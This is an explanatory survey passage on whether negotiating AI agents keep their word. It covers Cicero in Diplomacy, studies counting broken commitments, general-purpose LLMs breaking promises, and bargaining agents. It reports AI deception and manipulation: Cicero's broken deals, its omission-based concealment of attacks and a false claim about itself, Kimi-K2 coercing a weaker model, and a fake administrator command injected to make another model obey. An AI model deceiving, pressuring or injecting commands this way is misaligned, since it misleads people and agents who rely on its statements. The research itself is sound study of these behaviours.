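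4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters reads the intent, the board and the conversation, and writes candidate messages. One is "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."
5. Several filters remove candidates that make no sense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.
6. Cicero sends one of the remaining messages and plans again. It also plans again whenever it receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits the orders from its latest plan.

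Cicero had to do all this quickly, because its games against people allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn and each message took 10 to 30 seconds to generate. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to update the orders. Cicero did not stop writing a message to France when news arrived from Germany, so a message could reflect a plan that was slightly out of date.

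### Labelling messages with plans

The language model learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 games on webDiplomacy. To learn to write from a plan, it needed to see each message with the plan behind it. The records contain only the orders players eventually gave, which can be misleading. If a player wrote "I won't attack Belgium" and then attacked it, a model trained on the actual orders would learn to write that message when planning to attack Belgium. Honest players also change their plans after later messages, so their orders are a poor guide to what they meant earlier.

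The researchers instead trained a second model, the intent model, to work out which orders a message implied. They wanted it to learn only from turns in which players had told the truth, so they used an early version of the language model to estimate how likely a player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This test is rough, since it can detect a lie only if the players' orders reveal it.

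The intent model labelled each message using only the conversation up to that point. The researchers added two lines in which both players said they had entered their orders, so that the model would predict what the players would do if the talk had ended there in agreement. They checked the results on 194 messages they had labelled by hand. With a basic version of the model, the predicted orders included those in the message 77% of the time. This rose to 93% with the added lines and better initial training, and to 97% when the researchers also removed the suspect turns.

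The language model then trained on all the messages, including the lies. Its training data paired the false "I won't attack Belgium" with peaceful orders, because the message implied them. The model therefore learned to write that sentence when the plan was peaceful, even though the human who wrote it was lying.

Two experts from the research team rated messages for 126 positions without knowing which version of the model had written them. Before any filtering, 93% of the messages written from intents were consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 83% for a version that saw the board but no intent and 76% for one that saw only the conversation.

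### The plan that Cicero gives the language model

This training makes the language model follow whatever plan it receives, even a false one. It could write fluent lies if the planner gave it peaceful orders while preparing an attack. Cicero's messages are honest when sent because its designers chose to give the language model the orders Cicero actually plans to issue. General-purpose language models have no such link between messages and plans. *When Agents Lie* (2026) found that when these models broke their stated commitments, their private plans usually already described the breach.

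For the other player's half of the intent, Cicero considers orders that the player might plausibly give and that a person might plausibly suggest at that point in the conversation. Orders qualify if each of two models rates them at least a tenth as likely as its top choice. Cicero then picks the qualifying orders with the highest expected score for itself, though its suggestions may well help the other player too.

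The link between message and plan is also weaker for promises about later turns. Cicero plans only the current turn, and a model that imitates people fills in the intended moves for later ones. In an exchange published by Meta, Cicero plays Germany and wants France to leave Munich. In return, France asks to have Liverpool and asks Germany not to attack London. Cicero agrees, and France says it will leave "in the fall". Cicero's planner had not calculated whether keeping its side of the deal would still be a good idea by then.

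### The other side's promises

Cicero has to decide how far to believe people who may be lying. It predicts what another player will do from how people usually act after a similar conversation and what that player would gain by acting differently. The researchers used a lie detector to prepare the training data, but Cicero does not use one during play.

An agent that only imitated people would be easy to fool. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which a model trained to imitate people plays England and has a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England has agreed to nothing, and the chance of sending it to Belgium rises to 85%. In human games, players write such thanks only when there was an agreement, so the model treats the thanks as evidence of one. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) explains that piKL corrects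 for this by also considering whether the move is good.

The same method deals with promises. Suppose France has agreed to a deal, and the model of human play rates France nine times as likely to keep it as to break it. Like Diplodocus, Cicero allows for several values of λ, the weight piKL gives to human habit. It averages over six of them, between 0.001 and 0.3. The piKL formula then gives these predictions, if the other players' moves stay fixed and we leave out an adjustment for how uncertain the position is:

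| Change in France's expected score if it breaks the deal | Predicted chance that it does |
|---|---|
| −0.01 | 5% |
| 0 | 10% |
| +0.01 | 39% |
| +0.05 | 60% |

Cicero therefore gives a promise some weight, but less as the other player has more to gain from breaking it.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how England's reply changes Cicero's plans when Cicero, playing France, offers to end the fighting between them. If England agrees to leave the Channel in exchange for France withdrawing a fleet, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will leave. It withdraws the fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, and attacks first. If England agrees but also asks France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws only the fleet, because moving the armies would make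 it too vulnerable.

### How much it takes to break a deal

Cicero chooses its own orders, a, by maximising

u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected score, given what it predicts the others will do, and τ(a) is the probability that a person in its position would give those orders after the same conversation. This is the piKL objective for a player who must choose a single set of orders. The designers wanted a single set so that the language model would have one plan to write from.

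Suppose Cicero has agreed to a deal, and the conversation makes keeping it nine times as likely as breaking it. The second term then favours keeping the deal by

0.003 × log 9 ≈ 0.0066.

Cicero breaks the deal if that would raise its expected score by more than about 0.007. If keeping the deal were 99 times as likely as breaking it, the gain would have to exceed 0.014, and at 999 times as likely, 0.021. Stronger assurances raise this threshold only modestly because the rule uses the logarithm of the probability.

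These are small amounts in a game where an equal share is 0.143. Suppose Cicero has 6 supply centres and the other players have 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 2. Under the sum-of-squares scoring rule, Cicero's score is 36/178, or about 0.20. If it takes a centre from one of the players with 6, its score rises to 49/180, or about 0.27. This gain of 0.07 is about ten times the gain Cicero needs to break the deal, so a little under a one-in-ten chance of capturing that centre would be enough if nothing else changed.

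Cicero also gives its own promises less weight than it expects people to give theirs. For a gain of 0.01, it predicts that a person would break the deal in the table 39% of the time, whereas Cicero itself would break it every time. Bakhtin and colleagues chose a smaller λ for Cicero's own orders so that it could depart from typical human play when that play was poor, but this also leaves it freer to break its promises. Cicero still gives them more weight than Diplodocus would, since at that agent's λ of 0.0001 the threshold would be only 0.0002.

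The expected score partly accounts for retaliation. The network that estimates it takes the board and recent orders as input, and was trained on games between human-like players who might strike back after an attack. It does not take messages as input, so it gives a position the same value whether or not Cicero had promised not to attack.

Members of the Cicero team, posting as MetaAI_Official in an online question-and-answer session, said that Cicero does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, added that it "only ever 'lied' by accident", because its messages matched its plan when it sent them and the plan changed later. On this account, a broken deal is a broken commitment rather than a lie. But nothing in the design requires Cicero to tell a partner when its plan changes, so the partner may keep relying on a message that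 is no longer true.

### Filters and silence

Telling the truth can hurt a player, because announcing an attack gives the victim time to defend. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to telling an opponent in rock-paper-scissors that you are about to play rock. People also seldom announce their attacks honestly, so hostile intents sometimes gave the language model a kind of input that was rare in its training data. The designers dealt with these problems by filtering the messages.

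| Filter | What it removes | Result in tests | Use in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 classifiers | Nonsense, such as mistakes about the board | Caught 83% of nonsense messages | Removed 53% of generated messages |
| Intent check | Messages that make the planned orders look less likely | Caught 65% of messages that contradicted the plan, and removed 24% of the rest | Removed 19% of generated messages |
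| Value filter | Messages that would lower Cicero's expected score | Experts preferred the messages it kept to those it rejected 62% of the time | Designed to apply in about 15% of cases |

The intent check protects honesty most directly, but the evidence for it is limited because the test set contained only 20 messages that contradicted the plan.

The value filter compares eight candidate messages. For each one, Cicero predicts what the recipient would do after reading it and estimates the score its own planned orders would then earn. If the best and worst scores differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of 1.1, it discards the bottom three messages and picks at random from the rest. If Cicero plans to attack Munich, for example, the message "I'm moving to Munich" scores badly because it would prompt Germany to defend the city, while a remark about Russia does not. Both messages may be true,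 but the filter keeps the one that hides the attack. This can produce deception by omission, because Germany may take friendly talk about Russia as a sign that it is safe.

Cicero sometimes stopped sending messages. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player quoted earlier on Diplodocus, told Dharna and colleagues that this happened when Cicero was about to attack someone or do something they would dislike. In his account, every candidate message was honest about the plan, and the filter rejected them all. The published value filter always keeps five of its eight candidates, so other parts of the system probably contributed. One of these may be the separate model that decides whether to send a message, which learned from human players, who also go quiet at times. The designers partly overrode this model by making Cicero try to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two game years.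 After that, they made it start a conversation with any player it planned to work with.

Zijlstra also reports that if Cicero's plans still involved working with the player, it would often open the next turn by apologising for not having seen their message in time and saying that it would otherwise have changed its orders. He presumes that it learned this from people, who often say such things after a silence. Players often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same person.

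When Cicero had received the message but not answered it, the excuse was false. The link between messages and plans could not prevent this, because an intent contains only orders, not a record of what Cicero has read or why it acted. The designers knew that the language model generated false statements about itself, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases that tended to appear in them, such as "timezone" and "previous game".

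Goff gave a more favourable account in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. He said that Cicero learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer direct questions honestly. He added that it performed better even when it openly told players it was attacking them, because they could then believe it when it said it wouldn't attack. If he is right, the value filter may have mattered less than its designers expected. They tested the filter by asking experts to compare messages, which does not show how it affected game results.

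### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its 82 opponents did not know it was a program. One said in a post-game chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the others did not take up the suggestion.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, which Meta describes as more than double the 12.4% average of its human opponents. This comparison slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because whatever Cicero gained also lowered its opponents' average. Its score was 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

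Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The player above it averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held within the league.

Cicero's messages helped it coordinate. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. They compared the orders Cicero gave with those it would have given before anyone spoke that turn, and with those Diplodocus would have given in the same positions.

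| Orders | Successfully matched support moves per game |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages | 1.6 |
| Cicero, before the turn's messages | 2.1 |
| Cicero, after the turn's messages | 2.6 |
| The people in the same games | 3.5 |

Talking thus closed about a third of the gap between Cicero's initial plans and human coordination.

### Did honesty help?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they reached human-level play by making Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", though they acknowledge that its messages sometimes contradicted its plans. *AI Deception* (2023) uses game transcripts to dispute the claim of honesty, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) compares Cicero's words with its moves.

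The league cannot show whether honesty caused Cicero's good results, because every game used the same design. MetaAI_Official also said in the question-and-answer session that the team never tested a version without intents with human players. The team expected such a version to frustrate players, who would then refuse to cooperate and soon recognise it as an AI.

In simulated games, Cicero did no worse without intents, the planned moves on which it based its messages. Playing alone against six agents that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0%, while a version with neither intents nor message filters scored 35.5%. The imitation agents responded to the number of friendly messages and hardly at all to their content, so removing the filters helped by letting more messages through. Against six copies of Cicero, the version without intents scored 14.5%, almost exactly an equal share among seven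 players. These opponents were poor judges of honesty, so the results do not show how people would react to a less truthful agent.

Cicero's designers abandoned deception partly because the agent "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying", according to Adam Lerer, a member of the team quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. Cicero could estimate what a false message would gain on the current turn, but not how much harder it would be to work with the same player later, so it would have lied too often.

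Bakhtin and colleagues note that Cicero considered messages only for their effect on the current turn's orders, and did not model how they might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. The honesty rule kept this weakness from leading to deliberate lies about its next move. But it did not prevent broken promises, because Cicero still decided whether to keep a deal without estimating how much trust it would lose by breaking it.

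## Whether Cicero and later language models kept their word

Cicero could promise something it did not plan to do, or promise something it did plan to do and then break the promise when its plans changed. Critics have accused it of both. General-purpose language models have also broken many promises in Diplomacy.

### The charges against Cicero

In *AI Deception* (a version appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examine transcripts of Cicero's games and conclude that the program was "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. This definition concerns only behaviour, so it applies whether or not a program has beliefs of its own. It also covers poker bluffs, and the paper lists those of Pluribus as an example.

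Park and colleagues judge a promise by whether the player makes it sincerely and then keeps it. Their most serious charge concerns a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, arguing that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack before it reassured England.

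Cicero clearly broke this promise. The order of the messages also makes the promise look insincere, but does not prove that it was. Cicero plans again after every message, so it could have dropped the attack before writing to England and returned to it later. Its planner also covers only one turn at a time, which makes a long plot unlikely. Knowing the intent behind the message to England would help settle whether the promise was sincere, but that intent would not specify what Cicero would do if somebody else invaded. Even if Cicero did not lie, it deceived England, which came to believe something false that helped Cicero.

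In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area between them free of units, but soon broke faith by proposing to Germany that the two of them attack England. Cicero may have intended to keep the agreement when it made it, since the transcript shows no earlier plan to attack.

In another game, Cicero played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement by attacking Russia, though it could have made the agreement sincerely. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains from Turkey and then attack Austria. This may be true, but Cicero's language model received no reasons for its orders, so the reply is not reliable evidence of why Cicero attacked.

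In the last example, which involves no promise, Cicero made a false statement about itself. A technical failure had taken it offline for ten minutes, and when another player asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Its designers had tried to block false statements of this kind. Park and colleagues suggest that this one may have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

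When the news agency AFP asked Meta about these findings, the company did not contest them, according to the Taipei Times (2024). It said Cicero was "purely a research project" whose models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the work in its products. Meta was responding to concerns about the risk to the public and did not address whether Cicero was honest.

A member of the Cicero team had said in 2022 that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. If this means that Cicero never attacked a player it had promised not to attack, the Russian player's experience contradicts it. The claim could still be true if it means only that Cicero never planned the attack while making the promise. This difference matters more to a designer than to the player who loses a supply centre, because an agent can break a sincere promise even when the link between its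 messages and plans works perfectly, whereas an insincere promise shows that the link has failed.

These transcripts show that Cicero could deceive people, but not how often it did. Park and colleagues chose them as examples and did not compare Cicero with the people it played against.

### Counting broken promises

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* makes that comparison. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. They recruited the people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 per game, which took about three hours. Most games lasted 14 turns, with ten minutes for negotiation in each. Unlike the people in Meta's league, these players knew they would face bots, but not which players were bots.

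The researchers needed to know what each player planned before talking, what they said, and what they finally did. Human players entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and the researchers recorded Cicero's intents. They also trained a program on several thousand hand-labelled Diplomacy messages to turn messages into a standard form from which they could extract moves.

Suppose player i tells player j that it will give order a, and let F_i be the set of orders that i finally gives. The message contains a broken commitment if

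a ∉ F_i.

Agreeing to another player's proposal also counts as a commitment. Now suppose that i suggests order a to j. If P_j is the set of orders j planned before the conversation and F_j is the set j finally gives, then i has persuaded j if

a ∉ P_j and a ∈ F_j.

For example, England suggests that Germany move a fleet to Sweden, but Germany had planned to move it to the North Sea. If Germany agrees and moves the fleet to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees but then attacks England in Norway, Germany has broken a commitment.

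Neither formula considers motives. The second counts manipulation and good advice alike, and it also counts players who would have changed their plans anyway.

| From | To | Messages | Broken commitments | Broken commitments per 100 messages | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | People | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76 | 10.9% |
| Cicero | Other copies of Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58 | 7.0% |
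| People | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2 | 8.6% |
| People | Other people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5 | 21.1% |

Cicero broke commitments less often per message than people did, but each copy sent about 205 messages per game, compared with about 107 for each person. Across all recipients, Cicero broke 130 commitments in the 99 places it filled, and people broke 98 in the 69 places they filled. That is about 1.3 per game for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each person. Per game, Cicero was hardly more reliable than people, and its lower rate per message mostly reflects how many messages it sent.

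### What the detector missed

The detector made many mistakes. Experts checked 4,792 messages and judged 28 to be deceptive. The detector flagged 39 messages, including 20 of those 28. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were deceptive, was therefore 20/39, or 0.51. Its recall, the share of deceptive messages that it flagged, was 20/28, or 0.71.

The 19 false alarms amount to about 0.4 per 100 honest messages, which is large compared with Cicero's rate of 0.76. Some occurred because the program misread conditional promises. In one case, Italy agreed to retreat to Budapest if another player drove its unit out of Serbia. The program read this as a promise to move to Serbia and recorded a broken commitment when Italy did not go there.

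The detector also missed deception that did not concern a particular move. One person playing Italy told Cicero, which was playing Turkey, that they could work together against Austria, but did not mean it. The message named no order, so the program had nothing to compare with Italy's moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that people often lie about relationships, so the figures may understate how often people deceived.

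The figures also omit Cicero's silences. Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero sometimes did not reply when an ally rejected its plan and proposed one that was worse for Cicero. An ally who took silence for consent could be badly mistaken, but a detector that reads messages would find no broken commitment.

The comparison between Cicero and people is therefore approximate. It would be fair if the detector made the same errors with both, but the researchers did not report its accuracy separately for each.

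### Lies and suspicions

People in these games also marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral. These labels give some evidence of sincerity, which orders alone cannot provide. In one exchange, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. The person playing France agreed, marked the reply as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Another person, playing England, told Germany that an army was staying in London and marked the message as true, but then moved the army to Edinburgh.

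People therefore sometimes made sincere promises and later broke them, and Cicero's developers explain many of its broken deals the same way. Of 1,611 sampled messages that people sent, the senders marked 75 as lies and the experts judged 16 to be lies, but only three messages were in both groups. Someone counting broken promises can thus flag almost entirely different messages from someone counting lies.

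People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero and 45 of their messages to other people as lies. These were about 5.3% of the messages they sent to Cicero and 2.0% of those they sent to one another, so they lied to Cicero between two and three times as often. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives the figures as 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold difference, because it divides both counts by all the messages that people sent. This exaggerates the difference, since people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to one another.

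Human players also suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies on receipt, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. In a survey after the games, players agreed in 45% of 42 responses that human players communicated transparently, but in only 17% that the AI players did.

These suspicions are poor evidence that Cicero lied more. Recipients marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but only five of these were among the 45 that the senders themselves had marked as lies. Choosing 162 messages at random would have caught about three. People couldn't see Cicero's plans, and they knew that some players were bots, so they may have judged messages more by whether the sender seemed to be a bot than by what the messages said. Cicero could also have seemed evasive because it left things out, which doesn't require saying anything false.

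### Persuasion

Cicero and people each tried to persuade others in around 8% of their messages. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other people, while Cicero succeeded in only 10.9%. Distrust may have contributed to the gap. Cicero's tendency to suggest orders that the recipient already seems likely to give may also have contributed, because an order the recipient was already planning is not counted as persuasion.

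Cicero was also hard to persuade, with people succeeding in only 8.6% of attempts. In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an article from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, co-author Jonathan May says that Cicero does not respond much to what other players say. He attributes its success to its knowledge of the game's moves, and says it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

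Cicero was a strong player. A copy of it won 20 of the 24 games. Copies filled 59% of the places, so they would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people. The difference was much smaller for France, where Cicero averaged 7.7 and people averaged 6.7.

To find out how much Cicero's messages contributed, Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which copies of it played all seven countries. In each game, only three randomly chosen copies could send messages. In 60 games, the three wrote normally. In another 60, they could exchange only information about moves and other game actions. In the last 60, the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old human games.

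When copies of Cicero played each other, the kind of message they exchanged made little difference. Players who exchanged only information about the game did best, but they gained just 0.2 supply centres compared with those who exchanged random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6). But copies of Cicero plan in the same way, so they may have had less need to talk than strangers would. In Meta's league, messages did help Cicero coordinate its support orders with people. The experiment shows that Cicero can play well without meaningful conversation, but it does not show that conversation is useless with human partners.

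### Language models without special training

Duffy and colleagues gave ordinary language models a written description of the board and had them use it to negotiate and choose orders. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games ended by the game year 1925.

To measure whether models kept their promises, the researchers analysed eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages and identified promises. If it found several, the analysis used the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared the promise with France's next orders and decided whether France had kept it. Attacking a partner, helping someone else to attack and failing to give promised support all counted as breaches.

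On average, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The rates depended heavily on what the model had promised.

| Model | Stay out of a conflict | Not attack, or protect | Join an attack | Support a unit or a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
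| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Kimi-K2's overall rate of broken promises was high mainly because it broke far more of its promises to leave other players alone than the other models did. It also made more promises to join attacks, which all four models usually broke. These made up about twice as large a share of its promises as of the other models', but this explains little of its high rate. With the same mix of promises as Gemini-2.5-Flash, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%.

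Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic drawbacks of different promises, because they mostly broke the ones that would have limited their freedom. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that a player can stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, while supporting another country's unit requires a correct order that matches that country's move.

### How many broken promises were mistakes?

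Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, depending on the model, and support orders gave them particular trouble. The standard instructions listed the moves a player could make and the ways it could support its own units, but not the ways it could support other countries' units. The model had to work those out for itself, so it could break a promise of support by mistake.

A model could also lose track of a promise. The instructions said it would not see the full negotiation when choosing its orders, and told it to write itself a summary. If the summary left out a promise, the model might not act on it. The general instructions also encouraged models to "expand aggressively" and avoid leaving units in place, which could conflict with promises to stay put.

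Invalid orders alone are unlikely to explain most of the broken promises. If each promise depended on one order and these orders failed at the usual rate, errors would break 6% to 14% of promises, well below the observed 35% to 51%. This calculation probably underestimates how often errors broke promises of support, but it overestimates how often they broke promises to leave another player alone. The software eventually replaced a failed order with an order to hold, and a unit that holds does not attack anyone. The first column of the table, where the rates ranged from 10.4% to 29.9%, is therefore the clearest evidence that models chose to break their word.

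Errors by the judges add further uncertainty. Duffy and colleagues compared three versions of the judge on 50 messages, and they agreed 84% of the time. Their kappa was 0.5, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. All three judges were GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness, so they could also make the same mistakes.

The researchers could investigate whether the models were sincere, because each model had to record in a private summary which moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to carry them out. A promise followed by a private decision to break it would be much stronger evidence of deception than a failed support order, but the published rates do not separate the two.

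In one example that includes the model's private diary, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, fully complied, but France invaded anyway in spring 1908. Kimi-K2 wrote in the diary that moving into Rome would disrupt Italy and prepare for further expansion, so the invasion was not a mistake in the orders. But the entry gives a reason for the attack, not for the peace offer of autumn 1906, so it does not show that the offer was insincere. The threat was manipulation by pressure, whatever Kimi-K2 planned to do afterwards.

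Kimi-K2 behaved very differently when it played Turkey against o3's Russia. It gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself, and Russia soon took the rest of its territory. Before its elimination, Kimi-K2 also passed Russia information about Italy. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 bullied weaker models and submitted to stronger ones. But its behavior might also have differed because it was in a strong position in the first game and a weak one in the second, and two games are too few to tell which explanation is right.

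### Good relations and good results

After each round of negotiation, each model rated its relationship with every other country from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally). As a country gained supply centres, the others usually rated it lower. The researchers therefore compared models when they held the same number of centres.

Other countries viewed o3 favourably even when it had many units, but viewed Kimi-K2 much less favourably. Yet these were the two strongest models, and their average game scores were close, at 41.2 and 40.6. The score adds up the years a player survived and its supply centres, with a bonus for winning early.

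Duffy and colleagues wondered whether o3's good relationships were limiting its score by making it less likely to take territory from its allies, so they had o3 and Kimi-K2 play the same test without messages. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points when players could talk (p = 0.79).

This fits their suggestion, but the evidence is weak. Talking reduced o3's lead by about 2.4 points, but the two p-values imply a standard error of nearly 3 points for that change, so it could easily be due to chance. Kimi-K2 might also have gained more from talking than o3 did, perhaps by threatening weaker players.

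A separate experiment tested which kinds of persuasion worked. Every other country, each played by a copy of Mistral-Small, began by considering Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey was told to improve those relationships in one turn of negotiation. Lies and apologies changed their ratings of Turkey more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness did.

Turkey could also insert a fake administrator command that told the recipient to obey. These commands succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lies, and shifted relationship scores much further. The experiment had only one target model, which received no advice about resisting such commands. It still shows that an agent can get another to cooperate without giving it a good reason, so a rise in an agent's relationship scores doesn't prove that it deserves trust.

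### Why the two sets of rates cannot be compared

Cicero's 0.76% is a share of messages and Gemini-2.5-Flash's 35.2% is a share of promises, so the two figures don't show that Cicero was about 46 times as reliable. A player who sends 100 messages, makes four promises and breaks two would score 2% on the first measure and 50% on the second. Many Diplomacy messages contain no promise. About half of the messages that Wongkamjan and colleagues had people label contained nothing about moves or other game actions.

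The two studies also counted different things as promises. Wongkamjan and colleagues looked for specific orders, such as moving a fleet to Sweden. Duffy and colleagues included broad promises and implied agreements, such as suggestions beginning with "Let's", and let the judge count indirect violations. When there were several promises, they counted only the clearest.

Finally, the agents faced different situations. Cicero played all seven countries, against people and copies of itself, while Duffy and colleagues always assigned the tested model to France. Cicero also had a specialised planner to choose its orders, which the general-purpose models lacked. A fair comparison would have the agents play the same positions against the same partners, then measure the share of promises each agent kept, using one definition of a promise for all the messages.

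### What later studies measure

One possible response to these problems is to train language models to negotiate more like successful people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 human games for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and offering reassurance. Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more supply centres that game year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by building rapport at 0.20.

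These correlations do not show that the tactics caused the gains. Players who are doing well may have more to discuss, and longer conversations contain more tactics of every kind.

Li and colleagues then trained three language models on 18,420 human messages from turns in which the sender went on to gain supply centres. After training, the models' tactics were closer to people's, though the models still differed from people in how often they shared personal thoughts and offered reassurance. The researchers did not test whether the models played better or kept their promises.

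Training a model on messages whose senders went on to gain supply centres could make it less honest. If a player reassures a neighbour and then captures one of its centres, the reassurance would count as a good example. Cicero's designers tried to screen out dishonest turns for part of its training. Without such a check, a model could learn to sound trustworthy whether or not it will keep its word.

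In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested promise-keeping more directly, using nine newer models and six simple one-round games with three to five players. They told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its real choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rate was 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, 63.9% for GPT-5, 56.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29.4% for Qwen3-30B.

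Some of these broken promises hurt no one. In one game, players choose whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go. If all three players have announced that they will go, one who stays home avoids a loss and does the others no harm. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when any gain would come at the group's expense.

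The models had not written the announcements, so departing from one was at most a broken commitment, though Shi and colleagues call every departure a lie. A model might be more likely to keep a promise it wrote itself, but the test did not examine this. The instructions also told models to maximise their payout, and there was no later round in which a breach could hurt them.

A separate copy of the language model GPT-5.1 read the reasons that the models gave for 20,428 broken promises. Most models usually showed little or no sign of recognising that they were breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that models pursue payoffs without reflection, rather than deliberately deceiving. However, the models were asked for only brief reasons, so they may have recognised more broken promises than their answers show. If the conclusion is right, a monitor that looks for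 an explicit plan to deceive would miss most broken promises.

*Age of LLM* (2026) tested 15 models in a two-player war game in which neither side could see the whole map and players could send non-binding messages. Near the end of games, 28% of the messages from losing players contained threats that the sender could not carry out. The models also announced only 14% of the silos they built, compared with 41% of the tanks they produced. They may have been hiding the silos, or they may have forgotten to mention them. As with the failed support orders in Diplomacy, we cannot tell which from what the models said and did without evidence of what they were planning.

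## Bargaining between two parties

Diplomacy players find out at the end of each turn whether a partner moved as promised. In a bargaining game such as Deal or No Deal, each side's values for the items stay private even after the deal. A negotiator can therefore exaggerate how much it wants an item and still carry out the agreement, and the partner may never find out about the exaggeration.

### Learning to bargain from people

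Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers earned 15 cents per conversation, plus 5 cents if they got the maximum score. They reached agreement in 80% of conversations and averaged 6.0 points out of 10.

The first agent was a neural network that learned to predict both players' words from one player's items and values. It wrote fluent English but compromised too easily. The researchers then tried two ways of making it pursue its own score.

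One was to reward the agent for high scores. It practised against a copy of itself and shifted towards the words that had led to those scores. To prevent the drift away from English described earlier, the researchers kept the copy fixed and had the agent return to imitating human conversations after every four updates.

The other was to plan by simulating conversations. Before each message, the agent:

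1. writes ten candidate messages
2. simulates five ways the conversation could continue after each one, writing both sides itself
3. works out its score at the end of each simulation, and lowers it if the two sides might enter different divisions
4. sends the candidate with the highest average.

The table shows how the agents did with people. The first two columns count a failed negotiation as zero.

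| Agent | Agent's average score | Person's average score | Deals reached | Agent's score when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| With reward training | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The last agent outscored its human partners but scored no higher than the imitation agent had. It got much better terms when it reached a deal, but it reached fewer deals, which cancelled the gain. Its partners scored 1.6 points lower than the imitation agent's partners. The agent that used planning alone scored highest, and it reduced its partners' scores much less.

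The agent had learned to bargain against a partner that gave in too easily. Against the imitation model, the version with both methods reached a deal 94% of the time and scored 8.3 points to the model's 4.2. It often repeated the same demand in different words, which worked on the model, but many people preferred to walk away with nothing rather than accept.

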